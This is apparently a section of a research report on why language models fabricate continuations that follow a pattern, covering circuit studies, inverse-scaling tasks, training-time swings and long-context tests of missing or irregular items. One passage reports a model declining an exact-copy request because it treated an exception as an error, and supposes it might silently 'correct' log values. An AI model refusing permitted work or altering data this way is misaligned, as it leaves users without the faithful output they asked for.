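To find the mechanism in Gemma-2 (9B), Ye and colleagues ran the model on ordinary sums and on off-by-one sums. They then swapped internal activations from the first run into the second, a few at a time, and recorded which swaps turned the answer from 7 back towards 6. This pointed to a circuit built much like the induction circuit, which they call function induction. They propose that it works in these steps:

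1. At the equals sign in "1+1=", early layers compute the ordinary sum, 2.
2. The next token is 3. Previous-token heads at that position attend back to the equals sign and register the difference between 2 and 3.
3. At the final equals sign, after "3+3", function induction heads attend to the earlier answers and bring forward the rule "add 1".
4. Heads in the last two layers combine this with the ordinary sum, 6, to give 7.

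An induction head copies a token, while a function induction head passes on an operation that the model can apply to a number it has not seen before.

Ablation supported the third step. Given 16 examples, the model got 86% of off-by-one sums right. Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums. Accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

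Each head supplies a different part of the rule. One raises the score of the next number up, another lowers the score of the original number, and a third raises the scores of all larger digits. When the researchers added the outputs of nine such heads to a prompt that only repeated numbers, the combined effect was to add 1.

Ye and colleagues found versions of this circuit in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models. In Gemma-2, ablating the same six heads also impaired addition with other offsets (−2, −1 and 2), a letter-shifting cipher, and multiple-choice questions in which every answer was shifted by one letter.

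This is the most plausible mechanism for 1261, but it isn't an exact match. In off-by-one addition, the model compares each answer with a sum it can compute, while in the log it would have to compare each reading with the one before. Ye and colleagues also don't establish what the feed-forward blocks contribute, and acknowledge that their circuit doesn't fully reproduce the model's behaviour.

One of their tests links the circuit to wrong answers. They gave Gemma-2 examples of two-digit addition in base 8, where each place counts eights instead of tens. The model seemed to treat this as ordinary addition with an occasional adjustment, such as adding 2. Some sums need no adjustment, since 60+16 is 76 in both systems. On 100 such sums, the model made 7 unnecessary adjustments, compared with none when the six heads were ablated.

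In those seven cases, the model apparently applied a rule from the examples where it didn't hold, and the error depended on six identified heads. But those heads also helped on sums that did need adjusting. The intact model made at least part of the change about a quarter of the time, and without those heads it never did.

### The missing link

None of these studies traces a fabricated item in a long document to a circuit. The largest model in which any of them ablated a circuit is Gemma-2 (9B), which is far smaller than the leading commercial models. Their prompts were mostly short sequences, sums and passages. The task was to give the next item, and no prompt asked whether an item was present. Other work has connected wrong answers to false induction heads, which are late-layer heads that copy wrong labels from earlier examples. Those labels are in the context, however, unlike the reading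 for entry 287.

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on how models work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what researchers understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow. Closing that gap for the log would take an experiment on a large deployed model that answers "1261" when asked about the missing entry 287. Researchers would have to find components whose ablation makes the model answer that the entry is missing, then check that it can still report the entries that are there. Without that check, they couldn't tell whether they had found the source of the fabrication or had only damaged the model's ability to read the log.

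## When the pattern beats an answer the model can work out

A wrong answer is easier to attribute to a pattern when the model can find the correct answer and the pattern's continuation differs from it. Researchers first built such prompts to learn whether larger models would handle them better, and for a while larger models did worse.

### An early test with two letters

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as developers train them with more computing power. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran the contest, describe it in *Inverse Scaling*. Tomasz Korbak's Pattern Match Suppression was one of 11 winners from 99 submissions. In this task, the model must complete a series of six symbols that alternate between A and B "but ending unexpectedly", given the first five: A, B, A, B, A. Continuing the pattern would give B, so the correct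 answer is A. Human checkers agreed with the intended answer on every prompt they sampled.

A model only had to give A a higher probability than B, so guessing would score 50%. In every series except GPT-3, the smallest model got at least some prompts right, while nearly all the larger models got none. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models were worse at picking up the alternation. They call continuing the pattern a distractor task, an easier task that a model can perform instead of the one it was asked to do.

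If that explanation is right, accuracy should recover once a model can do the harder task. For Google's PaLM models, which had up to 540 billion parameters, accuracy did recover on 7 of the 11 winning tasks, although on three of those seven the larger models still scored below the small ones. Pattern Match Suppression was probably not among the seven. The only larger models that answered any of its questions correctly were two versions of GPT-4 and a GPT-3 series that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated responses.

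Worked examples in the prompt also improved the trend. One likely reason is that when every example ends with a break, the breaks form a pattern of their own, and a model that continues this pattern gets the answer right.

The task is only loosely a test of fabrication, because a model that writes B has disobeyed an instruction rather than misreported a fact. McKenzie and colleagues also concede that "unexpected" is vague. But the correct answer is very easy to find, and most of the larger models still continued the pattern despite the plain instruction.

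### Wrong labels

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) examined the internals of models as they followed a bad pattern. They gave each model up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new text to classify. The 14 datasets covered tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech and sorting news by topic. In the main experiment, every example had the wrong label, and the errors were consistent. In a sentiment prompt, for instance, all the positive reviews were labelled "Negative" and all the negative ones "Positive".

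On most datasets, wrong labels reduced the accuracy of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, by more as the number of examples grew. With 40 examples, wrong labels lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with correct labels. Random labels lowered it by 15 points, and prompts with half the labels wrong lowered it by 12.

A model could lose accuracy because it follows the wrong labels in the examples or because they make its answers more random. Nine of the datasets have more than two labels, so the two causes can be distinguished. Random errors would be spread over all the wrong labels, but after 40 examples, GPT-J chose the specific wrong label that the pattern predicted about twice as often as it did with no examples.

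### Reading the answer before the last layer

Halawi and colleagues suspected that the model had the right answer available and then overrode it. To check, they used the logit lens, which converts the vector after an earlier layer into token scores, as the model does after the last layer. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped at that earlier layer.

An alternative is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to find the answer in the model's internal vectors. Halawi and colleagues consider this too easy a test, because a probe may succeed on information that the model never uses. The logit lens needs no training and finds an answer only if the answer is already in the form that the model's output step reads.

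In the early layers, accuracy was about the same with right and wrong labels. It then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 for GPT-J on all but two datasets. In the later layers, accuracy tended to keep rising with right labels but fell with wrong ones. GPT-J's provisional answers after layer 16 were more accurate than its final ones on all but one dataset. Halawi and colleagues call this "overthinking" and saw it in all 11 models they tested, which had between 410 million and 20 billion parameters and included three instruction-trained models.

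The effect depends on the wording of the prompt. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 prompt formats for one set of film reviews. GPT-J's accuracy rose and then fell in ten of them, didn't in four, and was poor in the last even with correct labels.

They then switched off parts of three models' later layers to see which parts reduced accuracy. The table gives average accuracy (%) over the 14 datasets, with a standard error of about 1.5 points for each figure. Guessing would score below 50%, since most of the datasets have more than two labels.

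| Model | Wrong labels, full model | Wrong labels, late heads off | Wrong labels, late feed-forward blocks off | Right labels, full model | Right labels, late heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 54.2 | 54.1 |
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 61.7 | 60.9 |

In GPT-J, the attention heads were clearly responsible for the late drop. Switching off the heads after layer 16 raised accuracy by 10 points with wrong labels and barely changed it with right ones. Switching off the feed-forward blocks made almost no difference. The effect of the heads was weaker in GPT2-XL, and in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models, switching off the late heads didn't help at all.

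Even in GPT-J, the late heads explain less than half of the harm. With those heads turned off, accuracy was still 17 percentage points lower with wrong labels than with right ones, compared with 28 points lower in the full model. The wrong labels had already made GPT-J's provisional answers worse, so it would be too strong to say that the model reliably reached the right answer and then discarded it.

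### False induction heads

Halawi and colleagues used a toy task to find out which heads did the copying. In this task, a model sorts words into plants, sports and animals. Suppose "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" are all labeled "sport", and the next word is "beet". An ordinary induction head has no label to copy, because "beet" has not appeared before. A false induction head attends to the labels of the other vegetables and raises the probability of "sport". It matches categories instead of exact words, much like the head in Anthropic's 13-billion-parameter model that matched months and animals.

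Halawi and colleagues measured how much more attention each head paid to labels that followed words in the same category as the current word than to other labels. Heads with a large difference first appeared around the layers where accuracy had diverged. The five heads in GPT-J with the largest difference also raised the score of the wrong label much more than that of the right one. Sets of five random heads favoured neither label on average.

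Switching off these five heads, about 1% of the total, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right labels and prompts with wrong ones, averaged over the 14 datasets. Accuracy with right labels fell by only 1.3 points. Switching off five random heads did little and sometimes widened the gap. Halawi and colleagues chose the heads using only the toy task, so the same heads must copy labels in many kinds of text.

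The benefit was smaller for less regular prompts, averaging 31% of the gap when the labels were random and 15% when half of them were correct. Halawi and colleagues reported this five-head test only for GPT-J, and removing heads may work less well in other models, since GPT-NeoX gained little without its late heads. They set the heads' outputs to zero, which can disturb a model in unrelated ways, so the 38.9% may understate what the heads contribute.

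### Whether following wrong labels is a mistake

A prompt in which every positive review is labelled "Negative" could be a badly labelled dataset or a request to swap the two labels. If it is a request to swap them, a model that labels the next positive review "Negative" has understood the task and is not fabricating an answer.

Halawi and colleagues tested whether the model was merely learning new names for the classes. They replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B", which have no inherent meaning in this task, and reversed those instead. GPT-J's provisional answers were better than chance with the meaningful labels but not with the letters. The ordinary meaning of "Positive" therefore affected the computation, and the later layers counteracted that effect. But this result doesn't show which answer the user wanted.

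Researchers have scored the same behaviour in opposite ways. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models similar prompts with reversed labels and counted "Negative" for a positive review as correct, because it shows that the model learned the task from its examples. Either way of scoring is defensible if the prompt doesn't explain the labels. For fabricated continuations, wrong-label experiments are therefore better evidence about how models copy than about how often they err. Prompts in which every example is correct avoid this problem, because the examples give no reason to reinterpret the question.

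### Correct examples with a misleading pattern

Two other winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize used correct examples. Hindsight Neglect describes ten bets and gives the correct answer to whether taking each one was the right decision. In all ten, the player wins the good bets and loses the bad ones, so a model could answer by looking only at the outcome. In the final question, a player takes a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of gaining $5, and happens to win. Taking the bet was a bad decision, but a model that followed the pattern would call it a good one.

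Models trained with little computing power answered almost at random, and models trained with more did worse than chance. Three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did progressively worse, but GPT-4 got every question right.

In Repetitive Algebra, the first nine questions have the answer 39, the tenth has the answer 35, and the last has the answer 39 again. Following the long pattern would give the right answer, but larger models in several series tended to repeat the 35 from the tenth question. A single exception was enough to change their answer, though it barely changed the next prediction in the worked example of Bayesian updating. This fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that some models weigh recent evidence far more heavily than old evidence. The variable names may also have contributed, because the published prompt calls the unknown c in both the tenth and last questions but a in the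 first nine. Results varied by series, and GPT-4 was nearly perfect.

### Answers that count upwards

The closest match to the worksheet of sums in the definition of a fabricated continuation comes from Wen and colleagues. Their illustrative prompt gives 8 − 7 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 192 − 189 = 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. All three answers are correct, but they also count up from 1. A model that continues the count answers 4 instead of the correct 8.

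The actual test had 32 examples, so the next number in the pattern was 33. Wen and colleagues also built versions with even numbers, number words and letters. In the letter version, the fourth letter of "WOMAN" is A, the third letter of "ALBUM" is B, and so on through ten examples. The model then has to name the third letter of "BLANK", which is A, though the next letter in the pattern is K. In four more datasets, the examples all had the same answer. For instance, eight short programs that all print 10 are followed by one that prints 35.

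Wen and colleagues ran these prompts on OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models whose developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies saved during pre-training. With these checkpoints, they could follow a single model as it trained. They compared only the probabilities of the correct answer and the pattern's answer, and averaged the results over four random selections of examples.

The largest OLMo3 model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 81% on the counting sums after 2.17 trillion tokens of training. At 2.19 trillion it scored 0%, meaning it gave the pattern's answer a higher probability than the correct answer on all 494 sums. At 2.21 trillion it scored 81.7%. Each change took about 20 billion tokens, less than 1% of the training up to that point. Wen and colleagues call such swings "mode-hopping" and found them in both families and across many of their tests.

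The checkpoints on either side of the collapse could evidently do these sums in prompts with the same pattern, and a model that had merely become worse at arithmetic would not prefer 33 every time. The zero at 2.19 trillion tokens is therefore some of the best available evidence that a pattern can override an answer a model can compute.

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo3 followed the pattern far more often. When four words in a row each contained two r's, it scored close to 0% on the next word throughout its training. This result is harder to interpret than the one for sums, because a small model may not be able to count letters even without a misleading pattern.

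### Ruling out simpler explanations

A sudden fall from 81% to 0% could have a dull cause, such as a noisy test or a bad checkpoint. Wen and colleagues checked several:

- **General instability.** The models' accuracy stayed steady on ten common datasets, including maths word problems, so the checkpoints had not lost their general abilities.
- **An all-or-nothing score.** Accuracy can jump when the probabilities behind it have barely moved. The swings also appeared in the difference between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers.
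- **Jitter from single training steps.** One more step on randomly chosen text left the answers almost unchanged, even with a large step size. The change must therefore build up over many steps.
- **Noise in the weights.** Averaging the weights of five checkpoints made the swings smaller but did not remove them.

The same checkpoint often followed the pattern on one dataset and not on another, so the word "mode" isn't quite right if it suggests that a checkpoint either follows patterns or doesn't. In the tests with reversed labels, results on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and results on sentiment were nearly unrelated to results on topics. Results on paraphrases of the same dataset rose and fell together. Larger models were more consistent across datasets.

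### Why a model might switch

Wen and colleagues explain the swings by limited capacity. In their account, a model learns simple copying circuits, such as induction and successor heads, early in training. Circuits that work out the answer form later and compete with the copying circuits for room in the network. Which kind dominates may depend on the text the model has just trained on.

Wen and colleagues tested the role of training text by continuing to train one checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model on three selections of data. With random data, the score on the counting sums kept swinging. Data from parts of the original run that had pushed the model towards the pattern kept it following the pattern, while data chosen for the opposite effect kept it giving the right answers. They describe the experiment as small and preliminary, but it is good evidence that recent training data matters.

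The part about competing circuits remains a conjecture, because the researchers didn't measure any circuits. The larger models' better scores are consistent with limited capacity, but larger models did no better than smaller ones trained with the same amount of computation. That is hard to explain by limited capacity alone, although at equal computation a larger model has also been trained on less text.

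The odds formula suggests another reason why such prompts are so finely balanced. All 32 examples perfectly fit both the hypothesis that each answer is the correct sum and the hypothesis that each answer is one more than the last, so they would give a model with flawless arithmetic no evidence for one over the other. Its answer would depend on the prior odds, and a modest change in those odds during training could reverse it.

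If the model is unreliable at arithmetic, examples that fit both the correct sums and the counting rule shift the odds towards counting. Suppose the model gives each correct sum a probability of 0.9, while the counting rule gives the same answer a probability of 1. Over 32 examples, the odds shift towards counting by a factor of about 29. At 0.99 per sum, the factor is only 1.4. This would help explain why a smaller model follows the pattern more often, and it implies that a longer list of examples does more harm to a model that is worse at the questions. Wen and colleagues didn't test this, and the steady results on ordinary maths problems suggest that arithmetic alone didn't cause the swings in the larger model.

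### From these tests to deployed assistants

Most of these experiments used base models. Instruction training helps in some cases but doesn't reliably fix the problem. It may explain why a GPT-3 series got some Pattern Match Suppression prompts right, but Anthropic's larger preference-trained models got none right. The three instruction-trained models that Halawi and colleagues tested lost accuracy in their late layers, as the base models did. All of these models are old and weak by current standards.

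The forced choice between two answers may matter more. A thinking model, which writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers, can first write that 68 − 62 is 6 and then copy the 6 into its answer. It can't do this when the test compares the probabilities of "6" and "33" straight after the question. The drop to 0% therefore applies to immediate answers, and a model that shows its working might get the same sums right. But many applications use immediate answers, for instance when a model fills in a column of a table.

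The prompts were also short. The longest repeated-answer or counting prompt had 64 examples, far fewer than the log's 399 readings. Every question had a correct answer that the model could compute from the question itself, and none asked for an item missing from the context. The tests are therefore more relevant to the exception at entry 150 than to the missing entry 287. Even that comparison is loose, because finding an exception requires reading a line rather than calculating an answer.

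A published checkpoint from the middle of training also differs from a product, which developers make by choosing one checkpoint, usually the last, and training it further. If the tendency to follow patterns keeps rising and falling during pre-training, two otherwise similar assistants could differ in that tendency partly by chance, though further training could remove the difference.

Old findings about language models often stop being true. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They called a finding expired if the trend across these models put the effect at a fifth of its original size or less by September 2026. They found that 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had become stronger.

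None of the expired or weakened findings that Queen and Zou name concerns a pattern that competes with a correct answer. The closest are two expired findings, that models fail at arithmetic in other number bases and at finding facts in the middle of long contexts. Most of the expired findings were capability failures like these, and GPT-4 succeeded on Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The leading assistants therefore probably now handle short prompts in which a pattern competes with a correct answer much better than the models of 2023 did.

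That is an estimate from similar cases, and it may not hold for a particular model. Queen and Zou note that a finding can go out of date even if the effect remains strong in some models. An easy, direct test is to give the assistant the same sums with and without the examples that count upwards, requiring an immediate answer in one run and written working in another.

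## Missing and irregular items in long-context tests

Tests with long documents are closer in length to the log than short lists of sums or labels are, but in the most common ones the model has to find something that is in the document and looks out of place there.

### Needle-in-a-haystack tests

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text about something else (the haystack) and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. One version in Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) uses essays by the investor Paul Graham as the haystack. In the needle, the narrator recalls that a college classmate's best writing tip was to write every week. The model has to answer a question about the classmate's best advice.

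A model could get a perfect score on this test and still fabricate continuations. The answer is always in the text, so the test doesn't penalize a model that would also answer when the text doesn't support an answer. Nothing in the essays suggests a different answer, so there is no pattern to follow by mistake. The question also shares several words with the needle, which makes the right sentence easy to find. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2026) adds that a needle is easier to find because it doesn't belong with the text around it.

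The log has none of these advantages. The line for entry 150 looks like the other 398 lines, and entry 287 has no line.

Chroma also tested whether a needle is harder to find when it resembles the surrounding text. In the Graham essays, models did better with needles about information retrieval than with needles about writing, a common topic in the essays. In a haystack of research papers, the needle's topic made almost no difference. Two haystacks are too few to settle the question, and because the needle was present in both, these tests don't show how models handle missing items.

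### Questions about absent items

To find out what a model does when an item is missing, a tester has to ask for a missing item. Roig's method, RIKER, makes the answers easy to score. Software fills a database with invented facts, such as the parties and rents of a set of leases, then uses templates to turn them into documents. The tester therefore knows exactly what each document contains and lacks. Some questions are about people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. Others are about a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease that has no such clause.

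*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) applies this method to 35 open-weight models, using about 172 billion tokens. It supports the objection to needle tests, because two models that were almost equally good at retrieval differed widely in how often they made up answers. With documents totalling 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air scored 90% and 91% at finding a fact in a single document. When the documents didn't contain the answer, Llama made one up 49.5% of the time and GLM 3.4% of the time.

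Fabrication generally became more common as the context grew. Roig tested all 35 models at 32,000 tokens, 26 at 128,000 and 11 at 200,000. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions that received a made-up answer, at the settings that gave each model its lowest rate.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
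| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B-A35B | 12.2 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3 4B 2507 | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.1 | 38.8 | 43.3 |
| Mean of the 11 models run at all three lengths | 23.6 | 26.6 | 39.1 |

Roig reports that no model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not tested at 200,000. Comparing the same 11 models at both lengths is more informative. All 11 fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though the size of the increase varied widely. Most of the average increase came after 128,000 tokens, and GLM 4.6 accounts for a good part of it.

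These are the most direct measurements of how often models answer questions about absent items in long documents, but they don't isolate the effect of a pattern. If many leases list a pet deposit, a model may come to expect one in every lease. But the other leases don't determine the amount, so a made-up figure isn't expected in the way that 1261 is. A longer context also contains more documents of the same kind, so the increase could come from the length, the number of similar records, or both. Roig didn't vary how regular the documents were.

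The rates are also a poor guide to current commercial assistants. Roig ran the tests around Christmas 2025 and included no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

### Noticing a gap

A model can't report a missing entry unless it registers the gap in some way. AbsenceBench tests this ability under favourable conditions. The model gets both the original text and the shortened copy and only has to list what is gone, which a simple program could do perfectly.

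Fu and colleagues used poems, changes to software code, and 1,200 sequences of numbers. The numbers were in ascending, descending or random order, with steps of 1, 4, 7 or 13. About a tenth of the items were missing from each copy. The F1 scores, out of 100%, combine the share of missing items that the model listed with the share of listed items that really were missing.

On the number sequences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 96.0% with its thinking mode on and 91.4% with it off. GPT-4.1 scored 57.5% and GPT-4o 48.1%. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29.5%, even though it is a thinking model. Contexts in AbsenceBench average about 5,000 tokens, which is short compared with those in needle tests. Mixtral-8x7B got a perfect needle score at a similar length but averaged 14.7% on AbsenceBench.

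These scores don't measure how often a model would fabricate a continuation. The model is never asked for the value at a missing position, and it can score low by overlooking gaps or by listing numbers that are still there. A regular pattern can even make a missing number easier to identify. If a sequence rises by 4 but the copy jumps from 117 to 125, the missing number must be 121. The published scores combine regular and random sequences, so they don't show whether regularity helped or hurt.

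### Omissions and insertions

Models had much more trouble finding missing lines than added ones. Fu and colleagues added lines about Harry Potter to the poems and code, at the same rate as they had earlier removed lines, and asked three models to list the additions. F1 scores averaged 95.7%, compared with 38.8% for omissions. The gap of 56.9 percentage points that the paper reports doesn't include the number sequences.

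Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of additions. A sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem, and even more in code. The prompt also included a hint that the extra lines concerned Harry Potter characters, but no such hint about the missing lines. A fairer comparison would insert lines from similar poems without describing them.

### Whether attention can find a gap

Fu and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty noticing deleted lines because of the attention mechanism. A deleted line has no position and therefore no key, so no head can attend to it.

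To test this explanation, they marked each gap with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of underscores. Averaged over both markers and three models, F1 scores rose by 35.7%. This is a relative gain, equal to about 16 percentage points. The "missing line" marker worked better. Its effect on the number sequences was as follows:

| Model | F1 without markers (%) | F1 with "missing line" markers (%) |
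|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 91.4 | 97.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.7 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 45.0 | 59.2 |

This is good evidence that models handle a visible marker better than an unmarked gap. It is weaker evidence for the attention explanation. Fu and colleagues didn't examine attention heads, and besides giving the heads something to attend to, a marker indicates that a line is missing and keeps the two copies aligned line by line. GPT-4.1 mini also scored only 59.2% when every gap had a marker, so the lack of a key can't be its only problem.

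In the log, entry 288 follows entry 286, and an attention head that compares neighbouring lines could register the jump. The circuit that Ye and colleagues found for off-by-one addition registers a similar difference, between a sum and the stated answer. The lack of a key may make gaps harder to detect, but Claude's score of 96.0% shows that some models can still detect most gaps in a sequence without markers.

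A question about entry 287 is slightly different because it names the missing item. The model has to look for "287" and recognize that nothing matches. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something. If it attends to the lines for 286 and 288, it may supply the readings the model needs to compute 1261. This would follow from how attention works, but AbsenceBench doesn't test it.

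### Single gaps and the placement of the question

Fu and colleagues also varied the share of missing items from 0 to 50% and found that models tended to score lower when fewer items were missing, especially for poems and numbers. They suggest that neighbouring omissions are easier to report because the model can list them as one continuous passage. If so, a single missing line in a log would be hard to report.

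The way F1 is calculated could also explain part of this result. If a model finds every missing number but also lists one that isn't missing, its F1 score is 99% when 50 numbers are missing but 67% when only one is.

Longer contexts went with lower scores for poems, where length explained 55% of the variation on average. For number sequences, length explained only 19%, so length alone is a poor predictor of whether a model will miss a gap in them.

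The position of the instructions affected some models' scores. Putting the instructions after the two sequences instead of before them lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on numbers from 54.2% to 42.5%, but hardly changed Claude's. Users who paste in a log and then ask about it are using the less favourable order.

### Follow-up work in 2026

Most of the models in *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* are now well over a year old. In June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash still ranked first on the project's website, with an average of 71.2%. That ranking doesn't show what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

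*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) extends the argument to models that check AI-written clinical notes for errors. A checking model can cite a false statement in a note, but an omission leaves nothing to cite. In one verification exercise, 32.2% of suspected wrong doses were confirmed, compared with 6.1% of suspected omissions. The paper relates this difference to how objectively each kind of error can be checked, so the difference isn't a direct measure of attention. The paper also points out that an evaluator can't mark a gap without already knowing where it is.

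### Copying a long run of identical words

AbsenceBench is about missing items, while Chroma's report includes a test with an exception, which is closer to entry 150 of the log. Chroma told models to make an exact copy of a text that repeats one word, such as "apple", except for a single different word, such as "apples". The test used seven pairs of words and texts of 25 to 10,000 words.

Chroma sells retrieval software, which selects relevant passages so that a model has less text to process, so the company benefits if customers believe that models handle long contexts badly. But it published its code, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

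Every model copied less accurately as the text grew. The main score is based on edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn the copy into the original. This score barely drops when the copy loses the unusual word. Ten thousand repetitions of "apple" take up about 60,000 characters, so writing "apple" for "apples" lowers the score by less than 0.002%. Chroma therefore also checked whether the unusual word appeared and whether it was in the right place.

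Models placed the exception correctly most often when it came near the start of the text, especially in long texts. When a model puts the exception in the wrong place, the expected word appears where the exception should be. That word meets the definition of a fabricated continuation, since the user asked for an exact copy. But the model still included the exception, so the error comes from losing count rather than overlooking it.

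A model can easily lose count in this task. After "apple", an induction head attends to tokens that followed an earlier "apple". A text of 1,000 words has almost 1,000 of these, and only one is "apples". If the head spreads its attention evenly, the exception gets about 0.1% of it. The log's lines are numbered, so a head can match "150" directly, which should make an exception there much easier to find than one in Chroma's texts.

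### Copies that don't stop

As texts grew longer, models often kept writing the common word until they reached the output limit, which Chroma set at up to twice the length of the input. The surplus words fit the pattern but aren't in the text, so they also count as fabricated continuations. But GPT-4 Turbo tended to write too many words for texts of 50 to 250 words, came close to the right number at 500, and wrote too few beyond that.

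Roig found similar runaway output when models answered questions about long documents. It was most common at temperature 0, where the program always picks the most probable token. With 200,000 tokens of documents, 2.59% of GLM 4.7's answers ran to the output limit at temperature 0, compared with 0.05% at temperature 1. Roig suggests that occasionally picking a less probable token breaks a repetition before it becomes self-sustaining.

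Some failures in Chroma's tests didn't come from following the pattern. At about 500 to 750 words, Gemini models began to produce words that weren't in the input. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped repeating "orange" and wrote what looked like part of a web address about a county sheriff. A drop in the copying score therefore reflects other kinds of error as well as fabricated continuations.

### Noticing the exception and treating it as a mistake

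Claude Opus 4 sometimes commented on the exception before copying the text, usually at 2,500 words or more. In one reply, it noted that "apples" appeared once among the repetitions of "apple" and offered either to copy the text as it was or to "correct" the word to match the pattern. In another, it described a single "sf" among repetitions of "San Francisco" as an error and declined to copy the text exactly.

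The model reported the exception in both replies, so neither is a fabricated continuation. But the replies show that a model can detect an exception and still treat the pattern as correct. If a program prompted the same model to clean up a log without asking questions, the model might change 702 to 713 at entry 150. Chroma didn't score replies that made no attempt at the copy, so its scores don't reflect this behaviour.

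### Shuffled text and false reports of absence

All 18 models in Chroma's tests did better when the sentences of the haystack were in random order than when they formed a coherent text. Chroma had expected needles to stand out more in the coherent text. The result suggests that the structure of a long text affects how well a model finds things in it, but Chroma doesn't offer a firm explanation.

Regular logs may not have the same effect. The order of sentences in an essay helps a model predict what comes next, but it doesn't suggest a wrong answer to the question about the needle. Shuffling the log would also leave each reading next to its entry number, so a model could still recover the rule. A test would have to compare answers to questions about the same missing entry in ordered and shuffled logs.

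Misleading sentences had a clearer effect. Chroma added up to four sentences that resembled the needle but didn't answer the question, such as one about the best advice from a college professor. Even one lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. GPT models had the highest rates of made-up answers and often stated them confidently. Claude models had the lowest rates and more often replied that they couldn't find an answer. The lines in the log all resemble each other, so the lines for entries 286 and 288 could mislead a model in the same way.

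A model that often reports that an answer is missing will sometimes be wrong. In a test with chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, a user asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and planting tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the dates weren't in the history, although they were. Chroma attributes much of the Claude models' drop in accuracy on long histories to such abstentions. A test of missing entries therefore also needs questions about entries that are present, since a model that always answered "not in the log" would never fabricate anything.

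### Learning a pattern from many observations

None of these tests measures how well a model learns a pattern. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) does, with six tasks on learning patterns and six on tracking changes. It tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and up to 512,000 for five commercial models.

In one of the pattern-learning tasks, the model reads a long record of rock-paper-scissors games between simulated players, some of whom tend to repeat a move after winning, and estimates how likely each player is to choose each move next. In another, it reads real games by a top chess player and predicts that player's move in a position the player had not faced before. In a third, it ranks papers as a simulated conference official would, after seeing how the official ranked others. In the remaining tasks, the model predicts market movements from numerical data, market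 movements from social media posts, and the outcomes of world events from news articles.

Most models did worse with long inputs, even though more observations should make these tasks easier. Some improved at moderate lengths. The table gives average results on the six pattern-learning tasks. A score of 0 is the average over all models and lengths, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation better.

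| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.51 | 1.41 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 0.52 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.34 | 0.11 | −0.68 |
| Simple guessing strategies | 0.13 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The fall was small for the leading commercial models, and GPT-5.6 Terra improved. Some of the steepest falls at 128,000 tokens happened because the input and the model's reasoning together exceeded the length the model was built for. The market tasks were hard at every length. On the one with numerical data, models chose the right answer from five options 22.9% of the time on average, compared with about 20% for guessing.

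LEAPS can't detect fabricated continuations, because every pattern-learning task requires a prediction. Its results do raise the question of whether a very long log is less likely to mislead models than a short one, since models may get worse at learning patterns as the context grows.

### Why noisy patterns differ from obvious ones

The odds formula suggests that this doesn't follow. In the worked example, each orderly line made the rule ten times more likely relative to varied text. A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 40% of the time and each other move 30% of the time is much harder to distinguish from one who chooses all three equally often. Each game where the player chooses rock multiplies the odds of the 40% hypothesis by 1.2, and each other game multiplies them by 0.9. Over many games, the odds grow by an average of about 1% per game, so it takes roughly 240 games to provide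 as much evidence as one line of the log.

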